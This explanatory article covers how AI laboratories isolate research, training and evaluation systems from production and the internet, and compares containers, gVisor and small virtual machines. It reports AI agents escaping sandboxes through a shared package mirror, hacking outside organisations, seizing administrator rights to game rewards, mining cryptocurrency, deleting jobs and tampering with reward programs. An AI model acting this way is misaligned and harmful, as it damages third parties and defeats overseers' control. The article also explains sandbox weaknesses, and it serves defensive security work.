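# Separating AI research and testing systems from production systems

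## What is being separated, and why?

An AI laboratory's research environment consists of the machines, networks and services on which staff train models, run experiments and test the results. Its production systems answer real users and hold their data. To separate the two, a laboratory gives each its own machines, network routes and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity and grant access), so that an intruder or a misbehaving program on one side cannot easily reach the other. Software companies have done this for decades, and AI laboratories adopted the practice. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

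### The parts of a laboratory

AI models are trained on clusters, which are thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) wired together to work on a single model. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A leading system's weights take up multiple terabytes, according to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The clusters also hold the laboratory's unpublished methods and the credentials that training jobs use to reach storage and other services. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI ranked unreleased weights above everything else on its research supercomputers.

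Part of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model makes its attempts in a reinforcement learning environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the examples of a code repository with a failing test to fix and a copy of the Airbnb website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. An environment often arrives as a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and runs it apart from other programs on the same machine. Outside vendors build many of these environments, and a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. The laboratory needs to protect the grader and, where there is one, the reference answer.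 A model that can read the answer can score well without learning the skill, and the training the laboratory paid for then teaches it to cheat.

Evaluations look much the same from the inside, but a laboratory runs one, often thousands of times, to measure what a model can do or tends to do. The model works as an agent, meaning that it acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. It does so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for untrusted code. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, every run had its own container with a command line, a browser and a package installer, and separate controls governed what the container could reach over the network. The model's weights can stay outside the sandbox. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to allow one connection out of the sandbox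 by default, to the interface that returns the model's answers, and to store the access keys elsewhere, which leaves little in the sandbox besides the test.

Internal coding agents are harder to classify as research or production. Laboratory staff use their own models to write and run code, and these agents work in whichever systems the employee uses. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff widely used Claude, its model family, for coding on research infrastructure, that some of the autonomous agents ran in sandboxes and some did not, and that a few employees used Claude on user data. Agents at Anthropic now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which its engineers would have refused them a year earlier. Claude also writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor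 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An agent with no access to production systems can therefore still write code that runs on them.

The office systems (laptops, mail, chat, the login service) matter mostly because they hold staff logins, and a researcher's login gives access to the research cluster. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices, and only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing model weights.

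Production systems hold customers' conversations and account details. They also hold model weights, because a model has to be loaded somewhere to answer requests. Anthropic, for example, served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Weights are therefore on both sides of the separation, but the copies in production are of models the laboratory has chosen to release, and they run behind safeguards: standing instructions to the model, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

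### The older practice and its two assumptions

Software companies kept three separate environments long before AI laboratories existed. Programmers write and try out code in development. A testing environment that resembles production then runs the code on invented or scrubbed data. Production runs only versions that have passed testing, and in a well-run company few people can release them. This separation lets programmers work without seeing customer records, and a bug found in testing deletes fictitious orders instead of real ones.

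Separation also lets a company relax security where lapses would do little harm. Test systems tend to have broader permissions, shared passwords and less monitoring than production, because tightening them would slow everyone down for little gain. This is sensible on the assumption that test systems hold little of value and the code under test does not try to get out. A faulty program can crash a machine or fill a disk, but when it meets a closed network port, it reports an error rather than looking for another port.

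Companies have always made some exceptions to the first assumption by copying live customer data into test systems, since real data reveals bugs that invented data misses. In AI research the assumption is false. Every set of weights exists in the research environment before it exists in production, and some never leave, so a thief who wants a laboratory's best model would target research systems rather than production. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, then the top of its line, and no plan to release it. OpenAI's July incident was also mainly the work of an internal prototype that the company never meant to sell.

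A stolen copy would also lack much of what makes a released model safe to offer. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 is the general release, while Claude Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the difference between them is Fable 5's broader coverage by blocking classifiers. Those classifiers are part of the service around the model, so a stolen copy of the weights would not include them.

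The second assumption also fails. OpenAI gives an example from training in which an agent had to save a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular last-updated time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to gain full control of its environment, and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. A persistent model and a badly built task are enough to cause this, even if the model is not malicious. Anthropic likewise warns that agents facing a task they cannot complete will often look for another way to do it. The problem is worse in cybersecurity evaluations than in most others, because they favour models that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles.

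Laboratories deliberately switch safeguards off in testing because a classifier that blocks an attack halfway through would prevent them from measuring what the underlying model can do. Some remove more than others. In the evaluations behind its July disclosure, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but left the models' own safety training in place. OpenAI has since tried to measure the effect of the missing layers. In preliminary experiments on one cybersecurity evaluation, its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. Although this figure comes from only one evaluation, it suggests that a model's good record with customers is a poor guide to how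 the same model will behave in a research sandbox.

Anthropic's wider lesson from its own incidents was that a capable agent is a substantial threat by itself, even in a test range that may look low-risk because it contains only fictional companies. The older practice set the strength of isolation by what the environment contained. An environment used to test an agent needs strong isolation even when nothing in it is real.

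### What still has to cross

In principle, a laboratory could cut every connection between its research systems and everything else. This is difficult because much of the traffic between them is legitimate. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Later that year, it worked on prototypes of this arrangement to find out how much productivity it would lose.

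A laboratory has to move finished weights into production to have a product. These transfers complicate a common defence, which is to limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Anthropic uses such a limit so that a thief copying terabytes would need a long time and be easier to notice. A release moves the same amount of data, so any laboratory with this kind of limit presumably needs an approved path for promoting weights, and that path becomes one of its most sensitive assets. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists the pathways that carry weights and user data among the things the team must protect, along with the computing clusters.

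User data and logs move from production to research. Developers use them to learn how people use a model and where it fails, and some turn them into practice tasks. Barber and Denain name Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as a company that can do this. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic trained models on production transcripts to test its defences against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Each such transfer moves customers' words into an environment built for experiments, which then holds more data worth stealing.

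Research code depends on packages, ready-made components that programmers publish in public registries, and an agent that cannot install them fails at many ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not want its sandboxes to contact those registries directly, so it had them fetch packages from an internal mirror, a server that obtains and stores copies. For some workloads it also added a web cache that passed on internet content under central control. Both are shared services that many workloads can reach, and the mirror could itself make requests to the internet. A sandbox with no outside route of its own may then gain one by getting the mirror to make the request, which security engineers call transitive access. OpenAI's agents got out through the mirror in July 2026.

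Researchers also need access, and their needs keep changing. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research infrastructure had to allow rapid changes and sometimes exceptions to the security rules, with other controls to compensate. A short list of permitted connections can work for a production service, but it is much harder to maintain for a research cluster whose users start a new kind of experiment every week.

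Meta's Research SuperCluster is an earlier example of a company choosing among these routes. Meta's previous research cluster, a 2017 design with 22,000 GPUs, had used only open-source and other public datasets. In January 2022 the company announced a successor with 6,080 newer and faster GPUs, due to grow to 16,000. Meta explained in *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) that researchers would now train on real examples from its production systems, including people's posts and pictures, for purposes such as detecting harmful content.

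Meta's cluster had no direct connection to the internet in either direction, and traffic could flow in only from Meta's production data centres. Before any data entered the cluster, a privacy review had to confirm that it was correctly anonymised or protected by other safeguards. The data stayed encrypted from storage to the GPUs, where the system decrypted it in memory just before training. Meta regularly deleted both the data and the keys. Four days after announcing the cluster, the company amended the announcement to acknowledge that some audio, images and video cannot be fully anonymised.

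This design is meant to keep user data from leaking. Meta's account does not cover what a training job might do to neighbouring systems or send back towards production. Those priorities were reasonable in 2022, because the vision, speech and language models Meta had in mind did not run commands of their own. The cluster has since been superseded. By March 2024, Meta had built two more for models larger and more complex than the SuperCluster could support (Meta, 2024).

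### Three boundaries

A laboratory that describes its research systems as isolated may be referring to any of three boundaries, and a system can have one without the others.

The boundary between research and production is meant to protect customers by preventing experiments from reading their data or bringing down the service they pay for. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its training and evaluation workloads "have typically run in sandboxes isolated from our production systems", wording that allows for exceptions.

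Separating research systems from the internet keeps intruders out and model weights in, and it protects everybody else from whatever is running inside. A laboratory can separate research from production well and still separate it from the internet badly. The machines in Anthropic's July incidents had no access to its sensitive internal systems or to customer data, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and the models used that connection to enter the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's incident likewise did not affect its products or its customers' data, but it involved a serious intrusion at another company. Meta's SuperCluster, by contrast, was closed to the internet and deliberately open to production systems.

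The boundary between one research workload and another gets the least attention, perhaps because a failure there may harm nobody outside the organization. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot be sure because no monitoring covered the agent. The deletion did not require any traffic to cross into production or out to the internet.

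The same boundary also exists within a single exercise. OpenAI once asked an agent in training to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent found a way into the library's storage and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy as a solution.

Workloads that share a service are connected through it, even if their containers are isolated from each other. If that service can reach the internet, a weakness in the third boundary also creates one in the second. OpenAI's August 2026 rules, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), address this risk. The company has designed its network controls so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

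## Whom is the boundary meant to stop?

Security engineers base a boundary on a threat model, which describes a possible attacker's initial access, goals and capability. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights by the attacker's capability, but initial access matters more when deciding where to put a boundary. A closed network can stop a foreign spy who has no account, yet it does little against an engineer who already works inside it.

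In August 2026, Anthropic described the threats it faces. They included the usual risk that someone steals weights or research, and two newer ones: its own models might break out of its systems, and an attacker might use AI models to break in. Ordinary staff mistakes are also a threat, because they can expose as much as a theft.

### Outside intruders

An outside intruder starts with only what a company exposes to the internet, such as login pages and its suppliers' software. At an AI laboratory, the most valuable targets are the model weights and unpublished methods, though customers' data and staff email are also valuable. The intruder has to take over one account and then use it to reach other systems, which security engineers call lateral movement. Separation is meant to make lateral movement difficult, but it does little to stop the intruder from taking over the first account.

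In late November 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard began guessing passwords at Microsoft. The American and British governments attribute the group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group guessed the password to an old account in a test tenant, a compartment of Microsoft's cloud that had its own accounts and served no production purpose. From there, the intruders reached the email of senior executives and of staff in departments such as legal and cybersecurity (Microsoft, 2024). They seem to have first searched for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024, more than six weeks after it began.

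A test account should not give access to an executive's mailbox, but Microsoft (2024), in guidance for other companies' defenders, described how intruders got from one to the other. The account lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, so guessing the password was enough to get in. The intruders then found an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. By taking over that application, they could grant themselves access to staff mailboxes. They did not need to break through a network barrier between the test and corporate environments, because the application's permissions already extended across it.

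The tenant may have held nothing worth stealing, which is the usual excuse for leaving test systems lightly guarded. The intruders valued it for what the application could do outside it. Microsoft says its current policies would require multifactor authentication if a team set up such a tenant today, which would fix the weak login. For leftover permissions, the guidance recommends auditing every account and application with high privileges, including those attached to identities nobody uses any more, and somebody has to keep repeating that audit.

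In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached production systems, customer environments, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence of a compromise in the customer-facing systems it hosts, so the boundary around production seems to have held. The stolen email also contained passwords and similar secrets that customers and Microsoft staff had sent each other, and the intruders were trying to use them. According to *ED 24-02*, a notice from the US defence information centre CSIAC about the emergency directive that followed, the stolen messages included correspondence with federal agencies.

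Anthropic was also breached through its office systems in October 2026, by Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency to sell AI security tools. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that the AI agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours.

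凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, includes both sides' accounts. In a draft report reviewed by the Post, Cathedral said it had reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and staff conversations on Slack about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not accessed customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or any model weights.

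Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days attacking the company's own software without success before turning to suppliers' tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then kept the commercial software switched off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic answered that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral maintains that it kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition,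 read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that is common wherever outside applications connect to company systems, and that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

Cathedral did not reach the weights, but this is only weak evidence of a working boundary between Anthropic's business systems and its clusters, because neither account describes an attempt to cross it. The intruders at Microsoft also began with staff messages, and Microsoft reported only some weeks later that they had used those messages to reach source code. A hostile group with Cathedral's access to Anthropic's chat would presumably have searched it for credentials.

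### Careless insiders

Employees start with the access their work requires, and most want only to finish that work. They become a threat when a shortcut or a wrong setting opens something to outsiders. A boundary limits how much one mistake can expose. The simplest boundary keeps anything meant for the public apart from everything else.

Researchers in Microsoft's AI division exposed private data when they published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Visitors downloaded the models through a link to a storage account. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the mistake, explains that the link opened the whole account instead of just the models. The account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys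 and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees.

The link also let anyone who had it delete or overwrite files. An attacker could have inserted malicious code into the models, and people who trusted Microsoft's page would have downloaded and run it. The link first appeared in July 2020 and was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after it was due to expire, the expiry date was changed to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later.

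Links of this kind are hard to supervise because the user's own computer generates them. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has no central list of them, and the storage account still looks private to an administrator. Microsoft's system for scanning its public code for such links did detect this one, but Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the finding was wrongly marked as a "false positive". Anthropic had a similar problem with automated checks on its reinforcement learning environments. Human reviewers dismissed some warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

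Microsoft and Wiz differ on how serious the exposure was. Microsoft said the exposure revealed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. However, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, and the second claim is hard to assess without knowing whether those passwords still worked. Wiz sells tools for finding exposures like this one, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Neither company reported that an attacker had used the link.

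Wiz suggests keeping material meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, which is easy to do and would have limited the exposure to files the researchers already intended to share. A stronger barrier between research and production would have made no difference, because the link led directly from the internet into research storage.

Staff can make this kind of mistake in new ways when they use agents. For example, an employee can accidentally start an agent with fewer safeguards than the task calls for. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its staff from doing this.

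### Malicious insiders

A malicious insider has the same access as a careless one and knows which systems matter. Such a person might want to sell secrets, start a rival company or sabotage a colleague's work. The boundaries most likely to hinder them are those between teams' work inside the research environment and those at its exits, where they could send files to a personal account.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said that its commercial projects were unaffected and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. If so, the damage stayed on the research side, but other researchers still lost work. This kind of sabotage would have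 been much harder if the intern's credentials had allowed changes only to the intern's own jobs.

In March 2024, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, for moving confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while he was secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The stolen material ran to thousands of pages.

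Business Today (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government in the period concerned. The seven trade-secret convictions remained. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

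Ding had founded a company in China in 2023 that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors pointed to documents about copying and upgrading Google's computing platform for Chinese needs. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI supercomputers, so a laboratory that guarded only its model weights would have missed the theft. Separating research from production would not have helped either, because an engineer with legitimate access to the documents was already inside that boundary. The place to stop him was where the files passed from Google's network to an account that Google did not control.

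Some spying doesn't use the network. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The criminal complaint relied on camera footage that placed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. Later footage showed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

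The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted him $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Whatever the court decides, network separation could not have stopped someone from recording a conversation in a meeting room, and the relevant defences are locks, cameras and searches of the office.

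### Misbehaving agents

An agent in training or testing starts with whatever its sandbox provides. It has no buyer for stolen secrets and is usually trying to complete a task or earn a high score, though training can also produce behaviour that serves neither purpose. The most useful boundaries against such an agent are those around each sandbox and between the training servers and everything outside them.

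While Alibaba's researchers were training ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service sent them a burst of alerts. Traffic from the training servers was violating security rules, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the project's technical report. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

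In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an address outside the company. A filter on incoming traffic might not have stopped it, because the connection began on the inside. The agent also diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for the agent's tasks.

Alibaba's sandbox system is designed to give every sandbox its own network rules and to enforce limits on outgoing traffic through a small intermediary program. The researchers do not explain how the traffic got past these controls, or whether the controls were in force at the time. The cloud firewall, a second layer, raised an alert even though the training curves had shown nothing unusual.

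The researchers think reinforcement learning led the agent to take these actions as side effects of using tools on its own. They give no count of the episodes and reproduce no logs, so outsiders cannot easily check that explanation against alternatives, such as something in the training tasks that prompted the behaviour. The incident is better evidence of how an agent's misbehaviour looks to a security team than of why the agent misbehaved. The researchers later built tasks with hidden security traps and trained the model on examples that avoided the traps.

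An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence about causes. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. They then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the security incidents of summer 2026, where another model made up the results of every command. In these simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with the program that set its own rewards.

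Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The comparison suggests that badly designed training tasks can produce an agent that attacks infrastructure to get a better score, even when nobody intends to train an attacker. All the attacks were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often such a model would succeed against real defences.

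### How far is an agent like a human insider?

Like an employee, an AI agent working on a laboratory's systems starts inside them with valid access. Some defences against human insiders therefore also apply to agents, above all least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its task requires. Other defences depend on facts about people that are not true of software.

Agents often work with borrowed credentials. A coding agent that acts through an employee's login can reach much of what the employee can reach. The logs may show only the employee's name unless the laboratory gives the agent its own identity. In the ROME incident, the alerts pointed to the training servers, and the team had to match two sets of records to learn that an agent was responsible. Anthropic wrote that its internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional approaches to access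 and monitoring were not built for. One of its responses was to reduce the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to weights or customer data.

A laboratory also routinely runs many copies of an agent, whereas a human insider has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might report the plan. The sandbox system in *Let It Flow* can run tens of thousands of environments at once. At that scale, even very rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere. If an agent tried to leave its sandbox in one out of 100,000 episodes, a million episodes would contain about ten attempts. Because the copies share the same weights, many of them may try to exploit the same weakness without coordinating.

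Agents also work quickly and do not get tired. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's business systems, while Microsoft took more than six weeks to notice the human intruders in its email. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning may be quick enough to stop a human thief who copies files over several months, but an agent's actions have to be checked before they happen. Anthropic now runs a classifier in its evaluations that can block an attempted escape before the command executes, end the task and alert a person.

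Ding was sentenced to prison and the OpenAI engineer lost his job, and the prospect of either presumably deters other human insiders. An agent has no career or liberty to lose. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic therefore modified the version of its classifier that monitors training, so as not to reward evasion.

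In other respects a laboratory has far more power over an agent than over an employee. It can stop a run at any moment, keep a complete record of the commands the agent issued and the text it produced while reasoning, and undo what the agent has learned. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. The company's investigators are also rerunning models from the July incidents with selected details of the situation changed, to see which details affect the decision, a test that would be impossible with a human suspect.

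These advantages depend on someone using them, and a full record is little help if nobody examines the relevant part. Before the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, using automated tools after the runs had finished. Stopping a run also does not undo what the agent has already done on somebody else's computer.

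The record of an agent's reasoning may also be unreliable. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Logs of commands and network traffic do not have this weakness, as long as the agent cannot alter them.

The insider analogy is least reliable on motive. Employers can look for grievances, money troubles or undisclosed ties to a competitor, but an agent can cross a boundary without any of these. In its preliminary analysis of the July incidents, Anthropic blamed recklessness, meaning that its models were willing to do harm to solve a narrow exercise, and motivated reasoning. The developers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when evidence of the real internet appeared, the models may have interpreted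 it to fit that belief. Anthropic has not yet established how much the models understood.

Such an agent's intent is closer to that of the Microsoft researchers who published the wrong link than to Ding's, but its method can be closer to Midnight Blizzard's, since it tries one route after another until one works. A careless employee who is denied access usually gives up, and a laboratory can tolerate some weak access controls on that assumption. OpenAI's agents did not give up, and in July 2026 they got out through a shared service.

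## How is untrusted code kept inside its own machine?

Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and devices. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. Anyone who takes over the kernel can read and change everything on the machine. Engineers therefore isolate untrusted code mainly by limiting how much of a shared kernel it can reach, and they run the riskiest code on a separate machine. Each increase in isolation makes the system somewhat slower, more expensive or less convenient.

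Bhardwaj, who builds sandboxes at OpenAI, advises engineers in *From fork() to Fleet* (2026) to treat all code written by a model as untrusted. One of Bhardwaj's worries is that an agent will try to become root, the account with full rights over a system.

### Processes and containers

The simplest way to run an agent's code is as an ordinary process alongside the machine's other programs. The process shares the kernel, processor and memory with those programs, as well as any files its user account may read. It can do damage without exploiting a flaw, for example by starting copies of itself until the other programs stop. A single flaw in the kernel would expose the whole machine.

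Linux can restrict a process to certain files and system calls. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that does this without administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that a container takes too long to set up for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Anthropic puts similar restrictions on Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent had to ask the user for permission 84% less often with these restrictions.

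A container gives a program its own view of the files, network and running processes, and caps the processor time and memory it can use. The caps mostly stop one job from starving another. But the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel, which leaves it "only one system call away from host compromise", in the words of gVisor's introduction to its security. One exploitable kernel flaw would expose the host and every other container on it. Operators can block system calls that a program does not need, but it is hard to predict which ones an open-ended agent will need, and a strict filter breaks legitimate tools.

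Containers remain the default because they add little overhead. Moore and Zenla (2025) timed a container under Docker, the most familiar container software, at 0.57 seconds from request to running program in *Goldilocks Isolation*. Both work for Edera, which sells a rival to the stronger systems described below, so they have an interest in making those systems look slow.

### A second kernel in software

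gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. The substitute is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux and answers the container's system calls itself. It makes a small number of calls to the host's kernel when it has to, and a companion program handles access to files.

An attacker who finds a flaw in the substitute kernel gains control of a tightly restricted program on the host. To take over the machine, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel, that the program can reach. The sandboxes on a host still share the host's kernel and physical processor. gVisor does not stop attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing, and it cannot protect anything the operator lets the sandbox reach.

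Calculations run at full speed under gVisor, but system calls are slower because gVisor intercepts each one. gVisor (2021) published timings by engineers at Ant, a Chinese payments company, for one of the simplest system calls. It took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, or 236 with a common kernel protection turned on. Under gVisor, it took 830 nanoseconds with one method of interception and 6,249 with another. The slower method is no longer the default, but most of the charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* still use it and so overstate today's overhead.

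How much gVisor slows a task depends on how often the program calls the kernel. In Moore and Zenla's tests, gVisor matched Docker at finding prime numbers, but a simple web-server test took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. Agents that install packages and compile software make many system calls, so their slowdown probably falls between those of the two tests.

A substitute kernel can also behave differently from Linux. This matters in reinforcement learning because a correct program can fail a test, giving the model a low score. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares results on 74,379 coding test cases with and without gVisor. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% on plain Linux. After the team fixed a series of bugs, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. One of those bugs had wasted 96.6% of a processor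 core in every agent's container. Some of the remaining differences came from badly written build scripts, whose timing errors showed up more often when system calls were slower.

Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. Tencent's figures are good evidence that gVisor is compatible enough for training, but they do not measure its speed or how well it resists attack.

### Small virtual machines

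A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, which the processor's hardware keeps separate from the host's. A program that becomes root inside the virtual machine, or even takes over its kernel, still controls only that virtual machine. The host can still be attacked through the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, and through the software that imitates their disks and network cards. A flaw in either could expose the host and every virtual machine on it.

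Traditional virtual machines imitate a wide range of old and new hardware, and each imitated device adds code that an attacker could exploit. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its serverless computing service, offers only a few devices and starts faster. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside similarly small virtual machines. Some designs also confine each device's software separately, so that a flaw in the virtual disk does not also give an attacker access to the network.

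Moore and Zenla compared these systems on one eight-core machine, with the container's files already stored on it. The figures below are averages of five runs.

| System | Start-up time | Processor test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | 572 ms | 368 |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 184 |

Kata's result suggests that a virtual machine does not have to slow down calculation. Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's low score to the software they used to run containers on it, which probably made poor use of the four available processors.

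Older sources give much shorter start-up times. *The Serverless Computing Survey* (2021) put both Firecracker and Kata at 50 to 500 milliseconds. Part of the difference is that Moore and Zenla timed the whole path to a running container, while Firecracker's developers had timed only the virtual machine's boot. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Firecracker was not the fastest to boot and that Kata generally fell short of the container speed promised in its slogan.

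A two-second start-up delay matters much more for a task that takes one second than for one that takes an hour. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared start-up on several kinds of infrastructure, with 100 trials of each configuration. The slowest option, a full virtual machine rented from a cloud provider, took more than a hundred times as long as the fastest, a commercial sandbox service. On the heaviest of the three workloads, the virtual machine took about 1.9 times as long as the sandbox.

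Operators can also hide the delay by starting sandboxes before they are needed. *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for reinforcement learning, did this for its graders. The graders waited less, but the service reserved more processor time, and *Sandman* could not establish that training as a whole became faster. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead prepared a set of small snapshots, each with the packages that some of the agents' programs would need. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing approaches, and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

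Hardware can be a bigger obstacle than delay. Most rented cloud machines are virtual, and many do not allow another virtual machine inside. The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine. Amazon's start at more than $4 an hour, according to Moore and Zenla, while its smallest virtual machine costs less than a cent an hour. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines.

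Strong isolation also keeps defenders from seeing what the code is doing. When Anthropic put its Cowork agent in a virtual machine on customers' computers, their security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Bhardwaj still recommends starting with small virtual machines, because engineers can usually fix a performance problem later, but a breach may permanently damage trust. Tencent's engineers consider gVisor much better suited to large-scale use. Their disagreement is partly about hardware, but the choice also depends on the model running inside. gVisor's main protection is that an attacker needs to exploit two flaws in sequence, and this protection weakens as models get better at finding and combining flaws. Virtual machines have flaws too, though they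 expose less code to attackers.

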